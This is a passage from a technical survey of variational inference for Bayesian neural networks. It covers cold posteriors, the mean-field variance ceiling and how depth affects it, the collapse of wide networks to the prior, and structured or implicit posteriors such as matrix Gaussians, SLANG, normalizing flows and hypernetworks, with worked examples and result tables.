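and not the posterior for the stated prior and likelihood. With $\tau=1/2$, every training example counts twice. The copies contain no new information, but $q$ narrows as though they did. In IVON, setting $\lambda$ above the number of training examples has the same effect. Shen and colleagues keep the two equal except when fine-tuning on small datasets.

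In the two-weight regression, $\tau=1/2$ reduces the mean-field function variance from 0.38 to 0.2 at both inputs. This happens to match the exact posterior at $(1,1)$. At $(1,-1)$ the exact value is 3.8, so the approximation is now 19 times too small instead of 10 times. Tuning $\tau$ on ordinary inputs would show only the improvement, even though the outlier AUC stays at 0.5.

A related dispute concerns cold posteriors, which are formed by raising the whole posterior to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below one. For a normal prior with mean zero, this is equivalent to counting the data $1/T$ times and multiplying the prior variance by $T$. In the regression, $T=1/2$ halves the exact function variance everywhere, to 0.1 at $(1,1)$ and 1.9 at $(1,-1)$. Lowering the temperature also makes a network more confident, which improves calibration if the network was underconfident and worsens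 it if the network was already overconfident.

Wenzel and colleagues started the dispute in 2020. They sampled from the posteriors of an image classifier and a film-review classifier. The averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD at $T=1$, but better at temperatures well below one. Cooling should not help on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the sampler is accurate.

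Later researchers looked to the model for the error. Aitchison argued that the likelihood is wrong for benchmarks like CIFAR-10, whose makers kept only images with clear labels. Agreement among several people is stronger evidence than one label, which can justify counting each example more than once. Noci and colleagues (2021) found that this curation, a poor prior and data augmentation can each produce the effect alone. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image, which makes it unclear how many examples the likelihood should count. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used a great deal of computation to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation and found that good predictions did not require cooling.

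In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) take the benefit of cooling as a sign that the ELBO alone does not give well-calibrated predictions. The original experiments cannot support that conclusion by themselves, because Wenzel and colleagues used samplers, not the ELBO. A mean-field Gaussian can benefit from cooling for a separate reason, which is that its function variance may be too large near the training data, as it is at $(1,1)$.

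One can also adjust the spread of $q$ after training. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024) scales it from zero, which leaves only the mean weights, up to its full width. As the spread grows, the error generally rises and the NLL falls, so the best setting depends on whether a user cares more about correct answers or good probabilities. Neither metric measures whether the remaining function variance matches that of the stated posterior, particularly at inputs far from the data.

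## How independent weights lose uncertainty, and whether depth restores it

In the two-weight regression, every mean-field Gaussian gives ordinary inputs and outliers the same function variance, so better training could not have helped. Networks with hidden layers are harder to judge because independent weights in different layers can combine into complicated functions. According to Foong and colleagues, a good approximation requires that the family of variational posteriors contain a distribution whose predictions resemble those of the exact posterior, and that the fitting method find it. They proved that with one hidden layer, the family can lack such a distribution. With two or more, the family contains one in principle, and the dispute is about whether the fitting method finds it.

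### A ceiling on the variance between two points

The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a line through the origin, with points $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of it, and a point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either. For every mean-field Gaussian,

$$\mathbb V[f(r)]\le\mathbb V[f(p)]+\mathbb V[f(q)].$$

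The same bound holds on lines parallel to an input axis, with the point where that input equals zero in place of the origin.

If the training data form two clusters, at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and the function variance is 0.01 at both, then the variance cannot exceed 0.02 anywhere between them. If the exact posterior has a function variance of 1 at the midpoint, the largest standard deviation the family allows there is about seven times too small. Because the bound holds for the whole family, changing the prior, optimiser or objective cannot remove it.

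The proof starts by writing the output as $f(x)=\sum_i w_i\psi(a_i(x))+b$, where $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$ and $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and biases that feed the hidden units. The law of total variance splits the function variance into two parts:

$$\mathbb V[f(x)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathbb V[f(x)\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{from the output weights}}+\underbrace{\mathbb V\big[\mathbb E[f(x)\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{from the incoming weights}}.$$

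Once $\theta$ is fixed, only the output weights and the output bias are random. They are independent, so their contributions simply add up:

$$\mathbb V[f(x)\mid\theta]=\sum_i\mathbb V[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathbb V[b].$$

Each $\psi(a_i(x))^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other. This makes it convex, meaning its value between two inputs never rises above the straight line joining its values there. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, so this part of the variance cannot form a hump between clusters. Correlated output weights would add the terms $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,\psi(a_i)\psi(a_j)$. If these are negative near the data, they lower the variance there and can leave it high between the clusters. The two-weight regression needed a covariance term for the same reason.

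The part from the incoming weights equals $\sum_i m_i^2\,\mathbb V[\psi(a_i(x))]$, where $m_i$ is the mean of output weight $i$. This part need not be convex, but along the lines in the theorem, each unit's variance grows steadily away from the origin on one side, and on the other side it never exceeds the value at the mirror-image point. Each unit therefore contributes no more at $r$ than at whichever of $p$ and $q$ its variance grows towards. Adding up the units and the convex part gives the bound.

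The result is stricter for dropout, which treats randomly switching off units as a distribution over the weights. If dropout does not remove inputs, the incoming weights are fixed and only the convex part of the variance remains, so the function variance at any point between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. If dropout also removes inputs at random, the variance is no longer convex, but its value at the origin still cannot exceed its largest value in any set of points that surrounds the origin.

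The convex variance is a fault here because the exact posterior variance of these networks has a hump, as both the long-running sampler and the infinite-width limit showed on two clusters of points. Convexity can be correct in other models, such as Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior variance is also convex. Foong and colleagues also trained 50-unit networks to reproduce a given variance curve with a hump, without using the ELBO. The mean-field Gaussian's variance was too low near the origin and too high away from it.

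Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend mean-field Gaussians and point out that the theorem is narrow. It covers only lines that pass through the origin or run parallel to an axis, so shifting or rotating the data can make it inapplicable. In a classifier, it limits the variance of each raw class score, which does not directly limit how often sampled networks choose different classes. It also weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. For a point inside a box centred on the origin, it bounds the variance only by the sum of the variances at all the corners. With 10 dimensions the box has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance inside to be up to 1,024 times the average at a corner.

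These objections limit what the theorem proves, but the fault also appears along lines the theorem does not cover. Foong and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random in five dimensions. Along the line joining each pair, the mean-field Gaussian was often more confident between the clusters than at them, while the infinite-width limit was less confident between them.

### What a second hidden layer makes possible

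The ceiling disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights can match any continuous mean function $g(x)$ and any continuous variance function $h(x)$ as closely as desired, over a bounded region. Their construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. Nearly all the weights have tiny variances, so the first of the two units can compute $g(x)$, up to a constant, and the other $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The output weight of the unit for $\sqrt{h(x)}$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The network's output is therefore close to

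$$f(x)=g(x)+w\sqrt{h(x)},\qquad w\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

which has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$.

This is an odd approximation to a posterior because all the uncertainty comes from one weight, so every sampled function lies either above the mean at all inputs or below it at all inputs. Under a real posterior, a function could be above the mean in one gap and below it in another. The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input but, as Foong and colleagues note, not the covariance between outputs at different inputs.

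They proved a similar result for dropout, provided that it does not drop inputs. If it drops a single input with probability 0.05, and the output has a standard deviation below 0.01 at two values of that input, the mean outputs there cannot differ by more than about 0.13, however many layers the network has. This is because in one draw out of twenty the input is dropped and the network gives the same output for both values.

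Farquhar and colleagues extended the result for Gaussian weights from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution at an input. In their proof, part of the network supplies a random number and the rest turns it into a draw from the desired distribution. They acknowledge that the network may have to be extremely wide and the weight variances extremely small, both of which can lead to a very low ELBO. They also acknowledge that the proof does not guarantee that variational inference will find such a solution.

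### Correlations from products of weights

Farquhar and colleagues also explain how depth can substitute for correlations between weights. Without nonlinear activations, a deep network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, which is the same as multiplying it by their product. The entries of the product can be correlated even if all the original weights are independent, because different entries depend on some of the same weights.

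A second linear layer can restore the uncertainty that the mean-field Gaussian lost in the two-weight regression. Suppose one hidden unit computes $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and another computes $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and their output weights are independent with variances 1.9 and 0.1. At $(1,1)$ the first unit is zero and the second is $\sqrt2$, so the function variance is $0.1\times2=0.2$. At $(1,-1)$ the first unit is $\sqrt2$ and the second is zero, so the variance is $1.9\times2=3.8$. Both variances match those of the exact posterior.

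However, this solution has a large KL term because the four incoming weights must stay close to $\pm0.71$. Under a standard normal prior, giving each of them a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 8 nats. In the original regression, ignoring the correlation lowered the ELBO by only 0.83 nats. The comparison is rough because the deeper model has a different prior over functions, but it shows how the ELBO can be higher for a $q$ without the correlation even when the family contains one with it.

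For networks with several outputs, Farquhar and colleagues proved that three mean-field weight matrices are enough to give every pair of entries in their product a nonzero covariance. They also showed that the matrix variate Gaussian, a common distribution with correlated weights, is a special case of such a product. Three matrices can't produce every pattern of correlation, because a $16\times16$ matrix has 32,896 separate variances and covariances, while three mean-field matrices of that size have only 1,536 parameters in total.

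ReLU networks are linear within small regions of the input space, so a similar product exists around each input. The proof for this case requires activations that never switch a unit off completely, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. The researchers expect the result to hold for ordinary ReLU units too. In a leaky-ReLU network trained on pictures of clothing, 12 of 20 randomly chosen entries of the product had distributions with more than one peak, even though each individual weight had a Gaussian distribution.

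### What the ELBO selects

Foong and colleagues measured whether fitting finds these better solutions. They defined the overconfidence ratio at an input as

$$\gamma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb V_{\mathrm{GP}}[f(x)]}{\mathbb V_q[f(x)]}},$$

where $\mathbb V_{\mathrm{GP}}$ is the exact function variance in the infinite-width limit. A ratio of 10 means that the approximation's standard deviation is ten times too small and its variance a hundred times too small. Below 1, the approximation is underconfident.

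They computed the ratio at 300 evenly spaced points on a line through two clusters of training data, using networks with 50 units per layer and one to ten hidden layers. The mean-field Gaussian and dropout approximations were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers did not fix this. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler agreed closely with the infinite-width limit for one and two hidden layers. They could not be sure that the sampler had converged for deeper networks, so the infinite-width limit is the only reference for those networks.

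The tenfold figure depends on the prior. In the main experiment, the prior standard deviation of the network's output was 10 to 15 at the cluster centres. With a much smaller prior variance, both approximations were less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them, particularly in deep networks.

A poor optimiser could have caused these results, so Foong and colleagues ran another test with two hidden layers of 50 units. They drew the data from the infinite-width prior, so the model suited the data. They first trained the network to match the mean and variance of the exact solution, which gave it the missing uncertainty between the clusters. They then gradually changed the training target to the ELBO and trained on the ELBO alone for another 100,000 steps. The uncertainty between the clusters disappeared. The optimiser had started from a good approximation within the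 family, so the objective caused at least part of the failure.

This also shows why a small KL divergence between weight distributions is an imperfect goal. The ELBO is higher for the candidate with the smaller divergence from the posterior over all the weights, even if that candidate has worse function variance in a gap.

### Choosing training examples on the Naval data

Underestimated variance matters in practice when decisions depend on it. In active learning, each new label goes to the example whose prediction is most uncertain, so only the ranking of the examples counts, as with outlier AUC.

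Foong and colleagues tested this on Naval, a regression dataset about ship propulsion with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model started with five random examples and chose 50 more, one at a time. The table shows the root mean squared error on test data, averaged over 20 runs, beside the error from choosing examples at random. A model that always predicts the mean would have an error of about 1.

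| Hidden layers | Infinite width, active | Infinite width, random | Mean-field, active | Mean-field, random | Dropout, active | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, active learning cut the error to about a third of that from random selection. With one hidden layer and a mean-field Gaussian, active learning raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, which is hardly better than always predicting the mean. The inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin. The mean-field network sampled many clusters not at all, including all those closest to the origin, and sampled too much from those far away. After 50 choices, its uncertainty was still lowest at clusters near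 the origin that it had never sampled. Dropout failed differently, because its uncertainty did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily.

Depth reduced the mean-field network's active-learning error to 0.31, but the gap between active and random selection narrowed partly because the error with random examples rose, from 0.15 with one layer to 0.32 with four. Even with four layers, the network's active-learning error was about six times that of the infinite-width model.

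Foong and colleagues chose Naval because they had already seen active learning fail on it, and most of its variation lies along a single direction, so many examples lie between others. The results therefore show how badly the approximation can fail, but not how often.

### Evidence from deeper and larger networks

Farquhar and colleagues examined the weights themselves to see how much assuming independence worsens an approximate posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. As they added layers, they made the layers narrower to keep the number of weights the same. They fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with all the correlations between weights and one with none, and measured how much worse the independent one was. The difference was large with one hidden layer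 and shrank rapidly with depth in linear, leaky-ReLU and ReLU networks.

This is direct evidence that deep posteriors can have peaks where the weights are nearly independent, but it does not show that all or most peaks are like this. Every sampling run started at a solution found by mean-field variational inference, which may favour peaks that suit a mean-field Gaussian. The analysis also kept only the dominant peak in the samples. Samples from the deepest ReLU networks are less reliable, as test accuracy fell from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 74.6% with ten.

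They then compared predictions on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. In networks with one hidden layer, a Gaussian with correlations between weights had a lower test loss than a mean-field one, but the two were level in deeper networks. The comparison used the best 10 of 100 runs, because training often failed. On CIFAR-100, they compared two versions of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training. One version treats the weights as independent, and the other includes some correlations through a low-rank covariance matrix. The log-likelihoods of the two versions did not differ visibly at any depth tested.

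Farquhar and colleagues collected ImageNet results from earlier papers. Noisy K-FAC is a natural-gradient method like VOGN, but it fits a matrix variate Gaussian.

| Network | Method | Weights | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | Independent | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Correlated | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG, diagonal | Independent | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
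| DenseNet-161 | SWAG, low-rank | Correlated | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG, diagonal | Independent | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG, low-rank | Correlated | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that correlations between weights matter much less in large networks. Their results support this for accuracy, which never differs by more than one percentage point, but the conclusion understates the difference in calibration. They call the diagonal version of SWAG "marginally worse" on ECE, although its ECE is about twice that of the low-rank version on both networks. VOGN, which is also diagonal, has little more than a third of the ECE of Noisy K-FAC, which models correlations. The SWAG comparison is cleaner because its two versions share a training method, while VOGN and Noisy K-FAC are trained differently. On CIFAR-10, the evidence that correlations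 improve calibration is weaker. Low-rank SWAG had the lower ECE on two networks, but on a third its ECE was 0.009, against 0.005 for the diagonal version.

Correlations can therefore still improve the calibration of a large network, although mean-field methods can be well calibrated without them.

### What remains in dispute

The theorems in the two papers do not conflict, because the ceiling on variance applies to networks with one hidden layer, while the proofs that a mean-field Gaussian can represent rich predictions need at least two. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a mean-field Gaussian can be a poor choice for small or shallow networks, and report that it did not do particularly well on small regression tasks in their own work. Both groups also accept that variational inference may fail to find a good approximation even when one exists.

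The two groups disagree about how well failures in small networks predict failures in large ones. Foong and colleagues compare function variance with a reference posterior under the same prior, which restricts them to small regression problems. Their active-learning networks had at most four hidden layers of 50 units and were trained on at most 55 examples. Farquhar and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration in networks of the size people use in practice, where a reference posterior is hard to obtain. A network can score well on these measures and still lose function variance away from the data.

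In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested the gap between clusters directly. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 1,500 points from a noisy sine curve, leaving out a stretch in the middle. With a mean-field Gaussian, this network became less certain in the gap, though not as much as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A network with one hidden layer did not become less certain there. They ran the experiment once, using a temperature of 65 that they had chosen from values between 0.1 and 100 to balance the prior against the data. The result shows that a fitted deep mean-field network can have uncertainty between clusters, but not that the unmodified ELBO would produce it.

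### Very wide networks return to the prior

The proofs that a mean-field Gaussian can represent rich predictions may require very wide layers. But Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as the layers of certain networks grow wider, the predictions of the mean-field Gaussian that maximises the ELBO approach those of the prior. The exact posterior still learns from the data in this limit.

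A linear network with one input and one hidden layer of $M$ units shows why:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_iu_i\,x.$$

All the weights have standard normal priors, and the factor $1/\sqrt M$ keeps the prior variance of the output the same at every width. Suppose fitting the data requires a mean output of 1 at $x=1$. If the weights are independent, the mean of $w_iu_i$ is the product of their separate means, so these products must add up to $\sqrt M$. Each mean $\mu$ adds $\mu^2/2$ to the KL term. Since $(a^2+b^2)/2\ge ab$, the means together add at least $\sqrt M$ nats, which is 10 nats at width 100 and 100 nats at width 10,000.

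The benefit of fitting the data does not grow with width. For a single observation $y=1$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, moving the mean output from 0 to 1 raises the expected log-likelihood by 50 nats. This gain outweighs the penalty at width 100 but not at width 10,000.

A $q$ with correlated weights can make the same change with a total KL divergence of only about half a nat, at any width. It keeps every mean at zero and gives each pair $w_i,u_i$ a correlation of $1/\sqrt M$, which again makes the mean output 1. The large KL divergence needed to learn from the data therefore comes from the assumption of independence.

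The general theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, with a fixed dataset and Gaussian noise of constant variance. It also requires an odd activation function, one whose output changes sign when its input does. Tanh qualifies, and a more general version of the theorem covers the sigmoid, which is odd once a constant is subtracted. An output bias can still learn the overall average of the data. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic, Coker and colleagues proved that the mean and variance of the network's output return to their prior values, and conjectured that the whole distribution returns to the prior.

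The theorem concerns the highest possible ELBO, so a better optimiser would only bring the network closer to this result. It does not directly explain the experiments of Foong and colleagues, who used ReLU networks of width 50. Its bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size. With $N$ training examples and $L$ hidden layers, they guarantee a return to the prior only if the width grows faster than $N^{L+1}$, which is a billion for 1,000 examples and two layers. The effect can appear at much smaller widths. On a dataset of two points, with outputs of $-1$ and $1$, one-hidden-layer networks more than 1,000 units wide had a mean output within about 0.01 of the prior mean. On two small real datasets, the test error of tanh networks also rose with width.

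ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which even an infinitely wide ReLU network does not return to the prior. However, on their two-point dataset, a ReLU network about four million units wide still closely resembled the prior, and on the other datasets wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse.

Whether depth slows the collapse is an open question. The bounds suggest that deeper networks must be wider before they collapse, but this may be an artefact of the proof. In linear networks, depth makes the collapse worse. The KL divergence needed to move the mean output by a fixed amount can grow as slowly as $M^{1/2}$ with one hidden layer, but grows at least as fast as $M^{2/3}$ with two.

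A network that has returned to the prior is underconfident at its training data, whereas the fault between clusters is overconfidence. It is also of little use for finding outliers. Under a prior with independent, zero-mean normal weights of equal variance within each layer, function variance depends only on the length of the input vector. A detector based on this variance would rank inputs by their distance from the origin, regardless of the training data.

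*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves a similar collapse for ReLU networks and for classification, but its model divides the sum over hidden units by their number, not its square root. The prior variance of the output then shrinks to zero as the network widens, so the result does not show whether ReLU networks also collapse under the usual scaling. Repeating the linear-network calculation with this scaling gives a KL term of $M$ nats instead of $\sqrt M$. To offset this growth, *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference* (2024) weights the KL term in inverse proportion to the number of hidden units. This lets a wide network learn from its data again, but down-weighting the KL term always overcounts the training examples.

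## Posteriors with correlated or implicitly defined weights

Correlated weights would raise the limit on function variance in a network with one hidden layer, and they would let a very wide network learn from its data while keeping the KL term small. But the full covariance matrix is often too large to use. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its covariance matrix has $10^{12}$ entries. Most of the methods below avoid that matrix by restricting which weights can vary together, which affects how they behave at outliers. The two-weight regression is a useful check because a Gaussian can match its exact function variance at both the ordinary input $(1,1)$, where it is 0.2, and the outlier $(1,-1)$, where it is 3.8, only if the two weights are correlated.

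### Matrix-variate Gaussians and pseudo-data

Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, treat a layer's weight matrix $W$ as one random object. It has a mean $M$, a covariance matrix $U$ for its rows (the inputs) and another, $V$, for its columns (the outputs):

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})=U_{ik}V_{jl}.$$

For the layer above, $U$ and $V$ have a million entries each. Louizos and Welling considered this too expensive and kept only the diagonals, which leaves one variance $u_i$ per input and one variance $v_j$ per output. The layer then needs 1,002,000 parameters, against 2,000,000 for Bayes by Backprop. With $r$ inputs, $c$ outputs and a standard normal prior, the KL term has a formula:

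$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i u_i\sum_j v_j+\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2-rc-c\sum_i\log u_i-r\sum_j\log v_j\Big].$$

They say the result introduces correlations among the weights, but the diagonal version does not, because any two different weights have zero covariance and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. This $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian in which the variance of weight $ij$ must equal $u_iv_j$, so it is less flexible than the one in Bayes by Backprop.

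The correlations come from a second device, pseudo-data. Each layer learns a few artificial inputs together with the outputs it should give for them, and the method conditions the random weights on these pairs. In the two-weight regression, start with independent weights of variance 1.9 and condition on one pseudo-input at $(1,1)$ with a known output. The function variance becomes

$$\frac{1.9\,(x_1-x_2)^2}{2},$$

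which is 0 at $(1,1)$ and 3.8 at $(1,-1)$. If the pseudo-output is itself uncertain, with variance 0.2, both values match the exact posterior. Louizos and Welling do place distributions on the pseudo-data, which add their own KL terms.

With $P$ pseudo-data pairs in a layer of width $D$, the computation for each example grows as $D^2+P^3$. At 150 pairs, the upper limit in the MNIST experiments, $P^3$ is about six times $D^2$ for a layer of 750 units.

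A network with two layers of 400 units had an MNIST error of 1.15%. On nine of ten small regression datasets, the method had a better test log-likelihood than Graves's 2011 mean-field method. The exception was Naval, where its log-likelihood was only 2.46, against 3.73 for the mean-field method. Its root mean squared error on Naval rounded to 0.00, the lowest of the four methods compared. A normal predictive distribution with negligible error has a log-likelihood of 2.46 when its standard deviation is about 0.034, which is at least seven times the actual error. The network was therefore accurate but badly underconfident on Naval. Neither set of experiments included outliers.

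### Low-rank structure

In the two-weight regression, the inverse of the posterior covariance (the precision matrix) has a simple form:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{9}{1.9}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{1.9}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The nine examples add precision in one direction, and the prior supplies the rest. SLANG, a method by Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *SLANG*, uses this form for whole networks:

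$$\Sigma^{-1}\approx AA^\top+\mathrm{diag}(d),$$

where $A$ has one row per weight and only $L$ columns. One column is enough to represent the exact posterior of the regression. The choice of precision over covariance matters in larger models. If 100 weights all saw the same repeated input, one column would still do, while a covariance matrix of the form "diagonal plus low rank" would need 99.

Training resembles the natural-gradient method VOGN. Each step draws a set of weights and computes a separate gradient for every example in the minibatch. SLANG then mixes the outer products of these gradients into the old precision matrix, keeps the $L$ directions with the largest eigenvalues, and corrects $d$ so that the diagonal stays the same. The prior enters the updates directly, so the method never evaluates the KL term, even though it has a formula for two Gaussians. Time and memory grow linearly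 with the number of weights, and $L$ is typically 5 or 10. The separate gradients can take more memory than $A$, because a minibatch of 100 examples needs 100 numbers per weight.

Mishkin and colleagues compared the covariances fitted by SLANG and by a mean-field Gaussian with those of a full Gaussian approximation on USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits. The mean-field Gaussian had nearly the right means but heavily underestimated the variances. SLANG did not, and its covariances became more accurate as $L$ grew. The full Gaussian is itself an approximation, so the comparison shows only how much accuracy a Gaussian approximation loses by treating the weights as independent.

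*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) makes far fewer quantities random. It multiplies an ordinary weight matrix, entry by entry, by the outer product of two random vectors, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. Weights that share a factor vary together, and the KL term covers only the vectors. A mixture of ten such posteriors increased the memory of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, by 0.4%. The paper reports state-of-the-art likelihood, accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, CIFAR and a set of medical records, including on shifted versions of the test data. The shifted inputs still have correct labels, so these results are not evidence about outlier AUC.

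### Multiplicative normalizing flows

A Gaussian has a single peak however its weights correlate. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, allow more complicated shapes by giving each input $i$ of a layer a random multiplier $z_i$, shared by all the weights on that input:

$$W_{ij}\mid z\sim\mathcal N(z_i\mu_{ij},\sigma_{ij}^2).$$

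The weights are independent given $z$, so local reparameterisation still works. Averaging over $z$ gives two different weights the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_k)\,\mu_{ij}\mu_{kl}$. In the two-weight regression, multipliers with a covariance of $-0.9$ supply the missing term if both means are 1. If either mean is zero, the covariance between the weights is zero for any choice of multipliers, so they cannot supply the term.

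The distribution of $z$ comes from a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns simple noise into a complicated distribution while keeping its density computable. A layer with a million weights and 1,000 inputs needs a flow over only 1,000 numbers.

The density of $W$ remains out of reach, because many values of $z$ could have produced the same weights. The method therefore trains an auxiliary distribution $r(z\mid W)$ to guess which $z$ it was, and bounds the entropy of $q$:

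$$-\mathbb E[\log q(W)]\ge\mathbb E\big[-\log q(W\mid z)-\log q(z)+\log r(z\mid W)\big].$$

Training maximises a lower bound on the ELBO, and the gap between the two is the average divergence between the true distribution of $z$ given $W$ and the guess $r$. A poor $r$ therefore overstates the penalty for correlated weights. Louizos and Welling also capped $\sigma_{ij}$ when computing the likelihood, at 0.5 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR, because this helped avoid bad solutions. They applied the same caps to the mean-field baseline, so neither network was trained on the exact ELBO.

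On MNIST, the small convolutional network LeNet had an error of 0.7% with the flow, 0.9% with the mean-field Gaussian, 0.6% with ordinary weight decay and 0.5% with dropout. The outliers came from notMNIST, a set of letters in the same format as the digits. A plot of how often the predictive entropy on these letters fell below each level showed that the flow gave low-entropy predictions least often. The network with weight decay had a median entropy close to zero.

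They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, training on five of the classes and treating the other five as outliers. The error on the known classes fell from 22% with the mean-field Gaussian to 16% with the flow, the same as dropout. But the two Bayesian networks had similar entropies on the outlier classes, so the richer $q$ improved the predictions without making the network more uncertain about outliers.

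### Hypernetworks with a computable density

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. When its input is random noise, it defines a distribution over those weights. Bayes by Backprop is the simplest case, in which the hypernetwork only scales and shifts each noise value separately.

Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, use an invertible hypernetwork $h$, so that the density of a sample $w=h(\varepsilon)$ follows from the change-of-variables formula:

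$$q(w)=q(\varepsilon)\left|\det\frac{\partial h(\varepsilon)}{\partial\varepsilon}\right|^{-1}.$$

If the hypernetwork is invertible, the KL term can be estimated by averaging over samples, without an auxiliary bound. But an invertible map needs as many inputs as outputs, which is impractical for a million weights. The hypernetwork therefore generates only the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, while the direction is learned as a point estimate. This reduces the number of random quantities from one per weight to one per unit.

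The reduction to random lengths can be harmful where the exact posterior is uncertain about a direction. The two-weight regression has a single output unit. If training fixes its direction at $(1,1)$, which best fits outputs far from zero, and the length has a prior variance of 1.9, then the function variance at $(1,1)$ is 0.2, the correct value. At $(1,-1)$ the output is zero for every length, so its variance is zero. The model would be well calibrated on ordinary inputs but completely certain about the outlier, with an outlier AUC of 0. A network with many units can vary in more ways, and Krueger and colleagues found little difference between random lengths and random whole matrices on a one-dimensional regression.

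They also showed that their $q$ can have several peaks. For the model $y=abx$ and data close to $y=x$, it had peaks at both $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$. Both solutions give the same function, so the second peak adds nothing to the function variance.

On MNIST, the error fell from 1.72% with independent Gaussian lengths to 1.37% with the most flexible hypernetwork, compared with 1.27% for dropout. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.9%, but most of that gain only brought accuracy up to the 72.8% of an ordinary network.

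Krueger and colleagues tested outlier detection on networks trained on MNIST and measured performance by AUC. They tried several scores and found that confidence in the top class worked best.

| Outliers | Ordinary network | Dropout | Bayesian hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR images in black and white | 0.956 | 0.987 | 0.966 |
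| Gaussian noise | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.892 |
| notMNIST letters | 0.811 | 0.978 | 0.901 |

The hypernetwork improved on the ordinary network for four of the five kinds of outlier, with the largest improvement on letters. Dropout, a much cruder posterior, did better than the hypernetwork on every kind except uniform noise, where the two were practically equal.

The most flexible hypernetwork tested lost its advantage when the outliers looked like the training data. In this harder test, one digit was left out of training and used as the outlier. Averaged over the ten digits, the AUC was 0.933 for the hypernetwork, 0.935 for the ordinary network and 0.951 for dropout. When the missing digit was a 4, the hypernetwork's AUC was 0.812, against 0.891 for the ordinary network.

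### Estimating the KL term without a density

If the hypernetwork is not invertible, it can still produce weights, but it gives no value for $q(w)$. Statisticians call such a distribution implicit. The entropy term in the ELBO depends on $q(w)$, but training cannot omit it. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is the only term that rewards spread, and that without it a hypernetwork would learn to ignore its noise and output one best setting of the weights.

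One remedy estimates the ratio $q(w)/p(w)$ with a classifier. Train it to tell samples of $q$ from an equal number of samples of the prior. The best possible classifier assigns to "came from $q$" the probability

$$C(w)=\frac{q(w)}{q(w)+p(w)},$$

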